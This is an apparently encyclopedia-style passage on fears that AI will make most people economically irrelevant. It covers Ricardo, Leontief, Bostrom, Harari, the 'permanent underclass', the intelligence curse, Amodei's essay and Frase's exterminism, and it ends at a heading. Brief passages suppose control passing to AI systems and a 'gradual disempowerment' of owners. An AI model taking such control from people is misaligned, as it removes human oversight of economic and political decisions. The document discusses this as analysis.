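# Fears that AI will stop needing most people

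## What people fear, and where the idea came from

People are economically irrelevant when nobody with money or power needs to buy their work. In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers, company heads and journalists warned that artificial intelligence could make most people economically irrelevant, and that they would then lose their political influence, their security or any say over the future. The fear combines an old economic argument about machines and wages with newer arguments about political power and about AI systems that pursue their own goals.

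### The chain of claims

People often voice the fear as one prediction. It contains at least five claims, and the evidence for each is different.

1. Machines come to do nearly all work at least as well as people and at lower cost. In the limiting case, full automation, this holds for every task. This is a claim about technology and prices.
2. Most people then have nothing to sell that would pay for their keep. This is an economic claim, and it needs more than the first, since some customers may still want a human nurse or singer.
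3. Governments, armies and the owners of wealth stop depending on the population for taxes, soldiers and labour. This is a political claim.
4. The powerful then neglect or harm the people they no longer depend on. This too is political, and it concerns what they choose to do with their new freedom.
5. Control passes to the AI systems themselves, so that even the owners lose. This is a claim about how AI systems behave and how far people hand decisions to them.

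A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next. An economist may expect wages to collapse but also expect voters to tax the owners of the machines. Someone else may think that rulers will stop depending on their citizens, yet trust courts, habit or decency to restrain them. The claim about AI control does not require a hostile elite, because even generous owners could find that they no longer decide anything.

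Economic irrelevance goes further than unemployment. A welder whose factory closes is unemployed, but other firms still hire welders, and her government still wants the tax on her next wage. She becomes economically irrelevant when no employer would pay her enough to live on, because machines do welding and every other job she could learn for less.

The feared outcomes also differ. Under neglect, a government stops repairing the clinics in a district that yields no revenue, though it wishes no one there ill. In an attack, a government sends armed men or drones to clear the district because it wants the land or fears the residents. Under loss of control, officials approve whatever the planning software recommends, and neither they nor the residents can change what it does. A guaranteed income might remedy neglect, but it would do little for residents whose government wants them gone, or for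 a country that no one controls.

### Terms

A bakery can illustrate most of the terms. The oven, the van and the building are capital, meaning owned things that help to produce income. The bakery's income goes partly to the bakers as wages and partly to the owners of the capital. The labour share is the part of a whole country's income that people receive for their work. Economists use "rent" to mean income from holding something scarce, beyond any reward for producing. If a railway station opens next door, for example, the bakery's landlord can charge more without producing anything more.

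Leverage is the ability to win concessions because others lose something if you withhold work, taxes, military service or obedience. Bakers who walk out the night before a public holiday have a lot of leverage, but they lose it once the owner installs a machine that bakes unattended. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what the people it serves want. If the owner tells his ordering software to cut waste and it buys so little flour that the shelves are empty by ten in the morning, the software is badly aligned even though it followed his instruction. A pension fund is also badly aligned if its managers run it for their own fees.

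### Ricardo's machine and Leontief's horses

The economic half of the argument is two centuries old. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, David Ricardo at first treated labour-saving machinery as good for everyone, apart from the trouble of moving workers between trades. He withdrew the claim that it was good for workers in a chapter added to the third edition in 1821. *Machinery Question, The*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the chapter a recantation and dates the start of the debate to it.

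In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for supporting his workers. In a normal year they produce food and necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 to pay for labour instead of £13,000. His profit is unchanged, but Ricardo calls the workers whom the other £7,500 supported "redundant".

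Ricardo came to think he had been wrong to suppose that a country's net income (what landlords and capitalists live on) could not rise without its gross income (on which workers mainly depend) rising too. If the net income holds up, he asked, "of what importance is it to the capitalist" how large the gross income is? The political fear is already implicit in that question. An owner can do as well as before, or better, while the people he used to employ become poorer, and he has no financial reason to mind. Ricardo concluded that the workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

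Ricardo did not want to stop the use of machines. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect where new savings are invested, without pulling capital out of existing jobs. He argued that cheaper goods let owners save more and later hire more, and that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad and lose the demand for labour altogether. But part of his argument depends on a premise he stated in passing, that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which would no longer hold under full automation.

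Ricardo also considered a farmer with a hundred men who finds that the food for fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses, so horses replace the men. In a later comparison by Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, the horses are the ones replaced. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* dates this comparison to 1966, and Leontief (1979) returned to horses and tractors in an article on technological unemployment. He developed the point in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints the chapter.

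Leontief argued there that steam power took over the work of muscles and so made workers' minds more valuable, because somebody had to guide the machines. Wages rose for two hundred years as a result. Computers take over mental work, so the same competition that pushed wages up could then push them down, along with labour's share of national income. Economists usually reply that a worker who loses a job in one industry will find one in another. Leontief thought this was no more valid as a general rule than the claim that horses replaced in transport and farming must have found other productive work. Accepting lower pay would protect workers only for a while. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats, but tractors keep improving and horses can't live on less than a certain amount of food.

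He also showed why the usual statistics might give no warning. Rising labour productivity normally signals that workers are prospering, but it can also rise as they lose their jobs. If a telephone exchange with 1,500 operators switches to automatic equipment while the number of calls stays the same, calls per operator rise as the operators leave, and labour productivity becomes infinite when the last one goes.

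Leontief accepted the economic claims but rejected the political ones. He wrote that if horses had been able to vote, their story would have ended differently. Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. For people, he recommended shorter working hours and income transfers. He assumed that votes would keep their power after labour lost its market value, which later pessimists dispute.

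Leontief wrote in 1983, when American unemployment stood above 10 per cent and seemed to climb higher with every business cycle. Conversable Economist (2016) points out that it later fell to 5.5 per cent or lower in several periods, and that the disruption appeared as dislocation and unequal wages. This record is evidence against predicting mass unemployment from each new machine. It is less relevant to machines that can do everything, which nobody had in 1983, and Leontief himself exempted creative imagination from his forecast. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, grants that a perfect substitute for human labour with any cost advantage would take all the work. But he objects that the words "perfect substitute" cover several steps, each of which could fail, and that even the tractor took more than one step to replace the horse.

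### Bostrom's rich, empty world and Harari's useless class

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, many of the others having been sent to meatpackers. The number later rose to just under 10 million because Americans grew rich enough to ride for pleasure. Pessimists tend to quote only the fall, but Bostrom also used the recovery to suggest that very wealthy people might one day pay extra for human service. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, adds the view of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines to go on complementing people and the rich to hire many personal servants. Ricardo had similarly observed that workers gain when the wealthy spend on servants and lose when they spend on furniture.

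Bostrom's main addition was to separate wages from income. If machines can replace people entirely, wages fall to what it costs to run the machine, which could be far below what keeps a person alive. But people, unlike horses, own capital. Bostrom put capital's long-run share of world income at roughly 30 per cent. Under full automation, that share would approach 100 per cent of a much larger total, so humanity as a whole could become very rich without earning wages. People with no capital, however, would have no investments to grow, and he noted that even in Denmark and Sweden 30 per cent of people report debts greater than their assets. They could still mobilise politically, and he thought a single country might then be able to support everyone on Earth with no larger a share of its income than many countries now spend on foreign aid.

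Bostrom's darker prospect is more distant, and in it even the owners could lose out. Digital workers can copy themselves in minutes, so their numbers could grow until each earns only enough to keep running. Human investors, slower and less skilled than machine investors, might see their fortunes grow more slowly than their rivals' fortunes. Competition could then favour minds without play, art or even consciousness, if those turn out to be inefficient. The result would be a society full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children". He presented this as an extreme case that nobody could rule out and attached no probability to it. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) reduced the idea to two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely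 without any human customer. The post concedes that the real economy is far more complex, so the example shows only that production without consumers is conceivable.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari called the people AI would leave behind the "useless class". Smith (2016), in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, reported on the London talk that opened Harari's world tour for his book *Homo Deus*. In an excerpt from the book, *The rise of the useless class*, Harari (2017) reasoned that organisms are algorithms and that a calculation does not depend on the material that carries it out, so no human skill is safe for good. He added that specialisation makes people easier to replace. A robot hunter-gatherer would need dozens of skills, whereas a machine that replaces a cardiologist needs only the few that cardiology requires. Harari stated as settled science that organisms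 are algorithms, but this view of life and mind is contested, and it does not show when machines would replace people. His point about specialisation does not depend on that premise.

Leontief had written about workers without jobs. Harari shifted the argument from the labour market to the state by describing people who would be not only unemployed but unemployable, "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value". He meant value to the economic and political system; their families would still value them. In a 2020 speech at Davos, he called irrelevance worse than exploitation. This is because exploited people have leverage that irrelevant people lack, since an exploiter loses something when the exploited stop working.

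Harari left open who would end up in charge. A tiny elite might own the algorithms, or the algorithms might become owners themselves, since the law already lets corporations hold property and sue, and temple gods owned much of Sumer 5,000 years ago. He worried less about feeding everyone, which he thought would probably be feasible, than about what would keep people occupied and whether belief in the sacredness of human life would survive.

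### The "permanent underclass"

By 2026 the phrase "permanent underclass" had overtaken Harari's. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought "underclass" into American debate in the early 1960s, for people whom the changing economy had left with too little work or none. According to City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, the word later came to mean poor people who lived on welfare although they could work, and whose habits supposedly held them down. The new usage doesn't blame the people it describes. The journalist Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026) describes a theory that people have a short time left to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour, after which everyone stays in the class they are in and those without capital live on welfare.

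Moneywise traces the fear to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and describes it as half a joke among technology workers, some of whom earn six-figure salaries. This account of the meme's origin is second-hand, since it relies on a New Yorker report. *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, by Pulsar, a company that sells analysis of online audiences, finds that the phrase "permanent underclass" is no longer tied to any one person and has spread beyond Silicon Valley. A trade in advice has grown up around it. Piper's *Can you tinker your way out of the permanent underclass?* (2026) describes early adopters who reassure themselves that knowing how to use AI tools will keep them out of that underclass.

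Heads of AI companies had been making related claims in more formal language. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that AI would shift power from labour to capital, and proposed taxes on land and on AI companies' shares. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that democracy's balance of power rests on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". In January 2026 he warned that a growing share of the population could fall into an underclass of people who are jobless or on very low wages.

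According to Sun, most people she knows in the industry think the median person is "screwed". Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with her, reports that Sun asked AI researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost none had any. These accounts come from private conversations within one industry, and Sun found that her sources became optimistic once she started recording. She also writes that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass. The wider public's worries are more immediate and fall well short of a belief that people will become permanently useless. In polling that the Democratic strategist David Shor presented in February 2026, at a fundraiser for a campaign on this issue, 72 per cent of voters were concerned that AI drives down wages for people like them, and 79 per cent were concerned that the government has no plan to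 protect workers.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "permanent". The software writer swyx expects an underclass and widening gaps, but thinks it is fatalistic to believe that nobody can climb out, since AI also gives people new ways to rise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that the outcome is a "societal choice" and that a country could decide to employ and pay many more teachers and nurses.

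People who take the prospect seriously disagree about what would follow. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful actors whose income comes from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people, which they call the "intelligence curse". The computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Peter Frase have considered an elite that goes further and dispossesses or kills the people it has no use for. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which everyone, including owners, loses control of the economy, culture and the state without any revolt by the machines. Others expect people to stay in demand, because customers will want human company and care or because trading with a less productive party can still be worthwhile. Still others accept that demand for human work may vanish but think people can live well if they keep property, votes or a legal claim to part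 of what the machines produce.

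## The view that those in power will neglect people they do not need

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could leave governments and companies with no financial reason to spend money on most of the population. They expect this to happen if nobody changes the incentives, but they don't think it is inevitable, and they wrote the series partly to propose ways of preventing it.

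### Two reasons to look after people

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine define "powerful actors" as states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape other people's lives. In the same chapter, they give two reasons why such organisations look after ordinary people. People bring them a return, usually in taxes or profits, and affect who holds power, through votes or a credible threat to the regime.

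A state that depends on taxes can't collect more than people produce, so to raise more in the long run it has to make them more productive. It therefore pays for schools and roads, runs courts that protect property, and keeps a safety net under people who take risks. Citizens who earn more can also demand more. Companies behave in a similar way when they need scarce skills. Silicon Valley firms have offered programmers stock options, free meals and a laundry service. The laundry service might stop a programmer from leaving for a competitor, even if it doesn't multiply revenue.

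The series contains a strong and a moderate version of this claim. In the strong version, powerful actors do not care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". In the moderate version, states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries for three reasons. The Enlightenment changed moral and political ideas, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and states gained an incentive to have free, educated and prosperous citizens. AI would make societies richer still and would affect moral ideas in ways that are hard to predict, but it would remove the incentive. The moderate version is easier to defend because it allows for sincere officials and habits of decency. It also gives weaker grounds for expecting neglect, which would follow only if the incentive caused much of the increase in care.

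### What changes for a firm, a state and an AI company

The argument assumes what Drago and Laine call labour-replacing AI, which comes close to full automation.

*The Intelligence Curse* describes a hypothetical large company in 2030 that can buy an AI system to do one junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. The system is 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any of the junior staff. Most companies would cut staff gradually. They would stop hiring graduates, let existing staff move up or leave, and use a recession or a bad quarter as the occasion for layoffs. Later systems would take over the work of managers and eventually of executives. The paper calls this "pyramid replacement". A chief executive who wanted to keep her staff would face rivals that had already cut their costs. Once no job needs a person, the company has no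 commercial reason to train anyone, raise salaries or offer parental leave. Regulation, unions, sceptical managers and clients who pay for prestige could slow the process. The paper describes the last step, a company with no human staff, as its most speculative.

A state would lose the tax on wages, and with it the financial return on schooling. Drago and Laine accept that parents will always want human teachers for their children, which people often cite as a reason some jobs are safe. But they argue that the state would no longer earn anything by funding the school, and parents without wages could not pay for it themselves. They expect governments to raise money from companies that run on AI and to spend it on whatever keeps those companies growing.

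People's effect on who holds power would weaken more slowly. Citizens could still vote and protest. But rulers have always needed soldiers who obey and officials who turn up for work, and AI and robots could eventually do both jobs. Automated surveillance could also help a government find the organisers of a revolt before it starts. An autocrat would then have little reason to listen to anyone. In a democracy the argument needs a further step, because voters can elect a party that taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income. Drago and Laine answer that states compete, and that a country that does this may fall behind one that lets its AI companies reinvest the money.

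The social-contract chapter of The Intelligence Curse draws a historical parallel from research by MacInnes and co-authors. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Ironworking later let states arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. States had little choice, because those that kept the less effective army risked defeat. The example supports a tendency that works over centuries. It is weaker evidence that a rich democracy would abandon its pensioners within a decade or two, and The Intelligence Curse acknowledges that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia.

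If an AI company's systems can do any job, other companies will have to rent them, and the AI company will collect a payment on much of what the economy produces. It could also enter those businesses itself. Its income would then be on the scale of a state's, but it would have few employees and no voters to keep happy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses" in a data centre. Building on that comparison, Drago and Laine say it would be as if a foreign nation more populous than any other had suddenly appeared, full of cheap and tireless workers and controlled by one company.

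### Why the authors compare AI to oil

The steam engine and the computer made workers more productive, so employers still wanted workers. A company that bought laptops for its analysts in the 2000s still needed the analysts, because a laptop couldn't take a task in plain English and produce a finished report. Drago and Laine think labour-replacing AI will be more like oil. Oil takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states control it, and it brings in money whether or not the population is educated. States that live mainly on income from such a resource, called rentier states, often serve their people badly. This pattern is known as the resource curse, though researchers dispute how general it is.

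Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, or the world stops wanting it, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. Drago and Laine point to Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme, which aims to support businesses of all sizes. AI does not run out and keeps improving, so a state that relied on it for income would have much less reason to prepare for a time without it. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries, staff its army and get the oil to port, but AI and robots could do that work.

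One warning sign, according to the paper, is state revenue that starts to look like an oil state's. The paper puts corporate taxes at 11.5 per cent of the average state's revenue in 2022 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. These figures aren't quite comparable, because corporate tax includes the tax on a supermarket chain with thousands of employees, while oil revenue can include royalties and the profits of state-owned companies. A better measure would be the share of revenue that depends on wages, counting income tax, payroll tax and the sales tax on what workers buy. Norway also shows that a state can rely heavily on oil without neglecting its people, which the paper attributes to the strong democracy and honest bureaucracy Norway had before it found oil. The sign would therefore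 show that a state could neglect its people without losing much revenue, but not that it was doing so.

There is also a good case that AI, unlike oil, won't earn its owners far more than it costs to supply. AI companies earn much of their money by charging for inference, which means running a trained model for a customer. According to *Up the Stack*, an analysis of this business, the leading models are much alike and customers can switch between them cheaply, so competition is likely to push the price towards the cost of running the model. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance falls fifty-fold a year at the median. Matching the original GPT-4 on difficult science questions cost $30 per million tokens (small pieces of text) in early 2023, and open models now do it for less than $0.10. Dubach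 also quotes the investor David Cahn, who compares the business to airlines. An airline has high fixed costs but can carry one more passenger for very little, so without a monopoly, fares tend to fall until there is hardly any profit.

One reply is that falling prices for an old level of performance don't show what the company with the best current model can charge. The other is that the profit may move to another part of the supply chain. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* finds that it goes to chip companies. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have multi-year contracts with the manufacturer TSMC and the memory suppliers, and newcomers cannot get similar contracts in a reasonable time. The excess profit therefore goes to TSMC, Nvidia and three memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron).

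The neglect argument depends little on which companies collect the profit. A state could live on taxes from chipmakers, power stations or landowners as easily as on taxes from AI companies. If competition removed the excess profit altogether, AI would be cheap for every employer, and employers would have more reason to replace their staff. Power would be less concentrated, however, because if anybody can buy good AI at cost, no small group controls it the way an oil ministry controls a well. The objection is therefore a good one against the prediction of a few all-powerful AI companies, but it does not show that people would keep the bargaining power they get from their work.

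### Who would buy the goods?

Many people are reassured by the argument that owners will still need customers, and so will have to make sure that people have money even when nobody earns a wage. Stiefenhofer (2025) makes this argument formally in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*. He expects wages to fall to zero, so that firms produce more than ever while fewer and fewer people can afford to buy their products. He thinks that to prevent a collapse, society would need something like a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), public ownership of AI, or heavier taxes on those who own it.

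His first model starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × (K + M)^a × L^b

Here Y is output, A is general productivity, K is ordinary capital, M is capital in the form of AI, and L is human labour. The exponents a and b describe how strongly output responds to capital and to labour. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is:

w = b × A × (K + M)^a × L^(b−1)

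Stiefenhofer concludes that the wage goes to zero as firms cut human labour towards zero. But the formula implies the opposite. He assumes that b − 1 is negative, so the wage rises without limit as L shrinks, because each remaining worker becomes more valuable. Output also falls to zero when L does. Formulas of this type treat human labour as something that production cannot do without, which is exactly what full automation would change. To get a collapsing wage, one has to assume that machines can fully replace people, for example by adding machine workers, N, to human workers:

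Y = A × K^a × (L + N)^b

Under the assumption about machines, each additional machine worker lowers every human worker's wage unless capital grows fast enough to keep up. Falling wages are therefore a reasonable prediction, but the prediction comes from that assumption and not from Stiefenhofer's calculation.

He gives no equation for the collapse in demand. He also does not model what the owners do with their income, and the outcome depends on that. Suppose that a country's firms sell goods worth 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. After full automation, the firms can produce 200, and all the income from sales goes to the owners. If the owners want only 40 worth of goods, the other 160 goes unsold and most of the machines stand idle. If they spend or invest the full 200, everything sells even though nobody earns a wage.

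Drago and Laine expect something like the second outcome. In a hypothetical economy of this kind, a mine sells copper to a robot maker, which sells robots to the mine and to a firm that builds data centres. An AI company rents the data centres and sells its services to the mine, the robot maker and the government. The government taxes all of them and buys drones. The owners spend their profits on large estates, security and perhaps a colony on Mars. Cafe chains and marketing firms close because their customers have no money, while landlords and energy companies earn more than ever. Slate Star Codex's two companies, which trade steel and mining robots and have no human customers, are the extreme case. The version with owners is more plausible because somebody wants what the economy produces.

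Even a few people could want a great deal, because rivalry does not have the limits that personal consumption has. If one state doubles its fleet of drones, its neighbour has a reason to do the same. Drago and Laine make this point in reply to people who expect abundance to end all conflict, noting that geopolitical tension has risen recently although the world has never been richer. Owners might still hold on to their money, in which case demand would fall short, as Stiefenhofer fears.

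His argument is more convincing for the transition. Today's shops, banks and landlords rely on customers who earn wages. If wages fell quickly, shops would close and mortgages would go unpaid long before factories had switched from making washing machines to making mining robots. A slump like that would give many owners a selfish reason to support cash payments to the public. A single company could not solve the problem by keeping its own staff, because they would spend most of their wages elsewhere. But the owners' selfish reason would disappear once businesses had shifted to serving rich buyers and governments, so being needed as customers might give people some leverage for a few years, but they could not rely on it after that.

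### A hierarchy that no longer changes

Laine also worries that nobody outside the elite will be able to join it, as he explained in his essay "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people.) A revised version of the essay is the third chapter of the series.

Talent is currently hard to buy. An investor with a billion dollars may not be able to tell a brilliant engineer from one who merely sounds brilliant. Brilliant people are also rare, and many care more about their own projects than about a salary. Investors therefore invest large sums in founders who have little money of their own, and some of those founders become powerful. Labour-replacing AI would remove these obstacles. Anyone who could pay for the computing power could run copies of the best AI researcher, which would work on whatever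 the buyer wanted. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI without looking for founders. Scientists and political thinkers would also lose their routes to influence. Laine thinks politics might be among the least affected careers, since most people probably want human politicians and politicians make the rules.

People who had capital when the change came would then keep their lead, and he doubts that governments would take it away. He cites the book *The Great Leveler*, which attributes every large past reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. In his best case, the world resembles a much richer and more static Norway. Everyone is comfortable, but people without capital can't affect anything beyond their own social circle, and a person might be important because an uncle worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy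 has almost unlimited power.

The writer Scott Alexander gave eight reasons for doubt in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. The one he finds "pretty likely" is that governments will intervene. Voters who oppose a wealth tax while the economy depends on investors might change their minds when faced with immortal, unemployed billionaires. Taxes could push the return on large fortunes below the economy's growth rate, so every old fortune would shrink relative to the economy. If a fortune earned 4 per cent a year after tax while the economy grew by 6 per cent, its share of the economy would halve in about 36 years.

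Alexander also thinks new fortunes could appear. Suppose investments grew a thousandfold in the first year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later. The widest gap might then be between people who were alive early enough to invest and people born afterwards. He adds that rich families might split their wealth among many children. He also points out that the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and there are only 3,000 billionaires, so settlers in space might live almost entirely among their equals. He admits that several of these scenarios are science fiction that nobody can prove.

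His most important point, about governments, assumes that a government will still obey voters when it no longer needs their work, which Drago and Laine doubt. Alexander accepts that cheap AI labour would remove one of the main forces that make countries work for their citizens, but he expects existing democracies to continue "at least for a while". The three writers disagree about how long that would last. Laine's historical evidence doesn't settle the question. The societies in *The Great Leveler* all depended on human labour, so they can't show what voters would do about owners whose wealth no longer depended on anyone's work.

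### Amodei on economic leverage

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long warning about the risks of powerful AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). The essay develops the point about economic leverage that he made to Axios in 2025, and treats the loss of that leverage as a separate problem from unemployment and government repression. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the fact that the economy cannot run without the population. If that stops being true, the unwritten bargain behind democracy may stop working, and a small group could control government policy through its wealth, which he worries has already begun to happen.

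Amodei starts with owners who are rich enough to capture the state, whereas Drago and Laine start with a state that no longer needs its people's taxes. He compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who owned the equivalent of about 2 per cent of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei thinks AI could produce companies worth $30 trillion and personal fortunes in the trillions. He also says that data centres, which already account for a substantial part of American growth, give the government a reason to go easy on technology companies. The companies, in turn, have been reluctant to criticise the government.

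In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few AI companies, "almost by accident". He runs one of those companies, so he has no obvious interest in drawing attention to the problem. But running an AI company doesn't make him an expert on how democracies fail, and in the essay he mostly endorses what others have written on the subject.

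One of his arguments relies on the leverage he fears people will lose. He tells billionaires to support a well-designed tax on extreme wealth, or they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Billionaires have good reason to heed this while the public can still force a tax through, but they could ignore it if ordinary people had already lost their influence. He also suggests that very rich companies might go on paying employees who no longer produce anything of value, and he urges those who profit most from AI to give away wealth and power. Drago and Laine are sceptical of plans like these. In the closing chapter of The Intelligence Curse, they allow that the people in charge may turn out to be benevolent, but they think neither history nor incentives suggest such an arrangement would last.

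### Countries without frontier AI

The argument so far has been about citizens of a country that has AI companies to tax, but most people live elsewhere. The policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks they have more to fear than the Californians who joke about joining the permanent underclass. His *Beware the Permanent Periphery* counts 193 countries without a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. American voters can press their government to tax, regulate or even seize the AI companies, but voters in Portugal or Kenya have no such power over them. Drago and Laine argue that governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners, and that rich countries would have less reason to admit immigrants whose work they did not need. They fear a "global caste system" based on country of birth. Amodei considers a narrower version, in which a growing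 share of the world's wealth collects in Silicon Valley and other places fall behind.

Leicht argues that access to the best models is already becoming a privilege. In April 2026, Anthropic released a Claude Mythos model to a short list of customers that included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to extend the list, the U.S. government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. An executive order later gave the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. By late May, a handful of American firms had been using the most capable model for two months while everyone else waited. Leicht thinks such delays could compound as the models become more useful for research and industry.

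Cheaper models might reduce the disadvantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes models that come close to the frontier at about a tenth of the price. It also describes small models from the Chinese company Alibaba that run on a phone and perform about as well as frontier models did a year earlier. A clinic or a school may not need anything better. Leicht replies that "good enough" has no fixed meaning where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or defending a network against hackers. He also doubts that the cheaper models will keep up, because their makers have less computing power and Chinese firms seem to be moving away from open releases. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on what a country needs AI for, and it would probably be greatest in defence.

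In Leicht's scenario, countries on the periphery keep getting richer at roughly the pace of the past two centuries, with better health care and more leisure. But the countries with frontier AI grow much faster, so the periphery's exports, such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits, buy a shrinking share of world output. The periphery ends up with little military or industrial weight and has to accept what stronger states decide. This outcome is milder than Drago and Laine's and concerns influence more than survival. It also applies only if AI remains as concentrated and decisive as Leicht assumes for the sake of argument.

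Leicht thinks a country can keep some leverage by supplying something the AI economy cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes memory. Germany, Italy and Japan could use their manufacturing skills to turn an AI system's designs into robots and medicines. Other countries could offer land and electricity for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there. He expects none of these positions to be permanent, though each could give a country time to find another. He adds that many low- and middle-income countries have no strategically vital assets.

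## The view that unneeded people could be attacked or dispossessed

Drago and Laine expect powerful actors to stop spending money on people who bring them no return. Some writers expect worse, because people without economic value still occupy land and use resources, and they can rebel. A state or an owner might drive them out or kill them, and with automated forces it might not need anyone else's cooperation.

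### The passage Bill Joy quoted

Joy (2000) brought this fear to a wide audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in Wired magazine. Joy, who was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people. If humans kept control of the machines, a tiny elite would run the large systems, and everyone else would be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system".

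A ruthless elite might decide to exterminate the people it no longer needed. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower their birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would feed everyone, find everyone a hobby and send the discontented for treatment. The passage compares this last arrangement to keeping domestic animals.

Kurzweil identified the passage's author only on the next page, as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. One bomb badly injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

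The quotation drew attention away from Joy's main subject, as The Register (2000) complained. He most feared technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered germs and microscopic robots. A small group could use these to cause destruction that had once required a state. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up some lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

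Kaczynski's passage lists what an elite could do but gives hardly any reason why it would choose the worst option. Joy's own worry that a few angry people could make a plague suggests a reason. An elite may come to see millions of people with nothing to lose as a threat.

### Frase's exterminism

Peter Frase, who writes for the left-wing magazine Jacobin, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. His essay *Four Futures*, written around the time of the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests and later expanded into a book, assumes an economy that needs no human labour. He argues that what happens next depends on whether there are enough energy and raw materials for everyone to live well, and on whether people share wealth as equals or an elite controls it. He named the four combinations in an interview with the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation.

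| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

Under rentism, the elite lives on income from patents and copyrights. Frase imagines a machine that can make any object, but its users must pay a licence fee each time, even for a cup of tea. The owners therefore need customers with money, so they share an interest in something like a guaranteed income, though each would prefer the others to pay for it. They also need guards to stop the poor from taking things, and Frase notes that surveillance drones could do this.

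Exterminism is the scenario in which the elite has both the power to harm people and a reason to do it. There is not enough for everyone to live as the rich do, and the rich have no use for everyone else. Frase describes a world "where the poor are merely a danger and an inconvenience", in a line from the book that Szetela quotes in a review. The rich retreat to guarded enclaves, and their treatment of those outside might range "from repression to outright extermination".

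One difficulty is that machines able to do all work should also make most goods cheap, so the scarcity has to be in things they can't easily produce more of, such as farmland, fresh water or a stable climate. Frase doesn't claim that this future is the most likely, and according to Szetela, he expects a mixture of all four. A reviewer for e-flux, an art and theory platform, thinks exterminism is in a sense already here, and mentions the Black urban populations that post-industrial societies have abandoned. But abandonment can shorten people's lives without anyone setting out to remove them, so it is closer to the neglect that Drago and Laine describe.

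### Four possible motives

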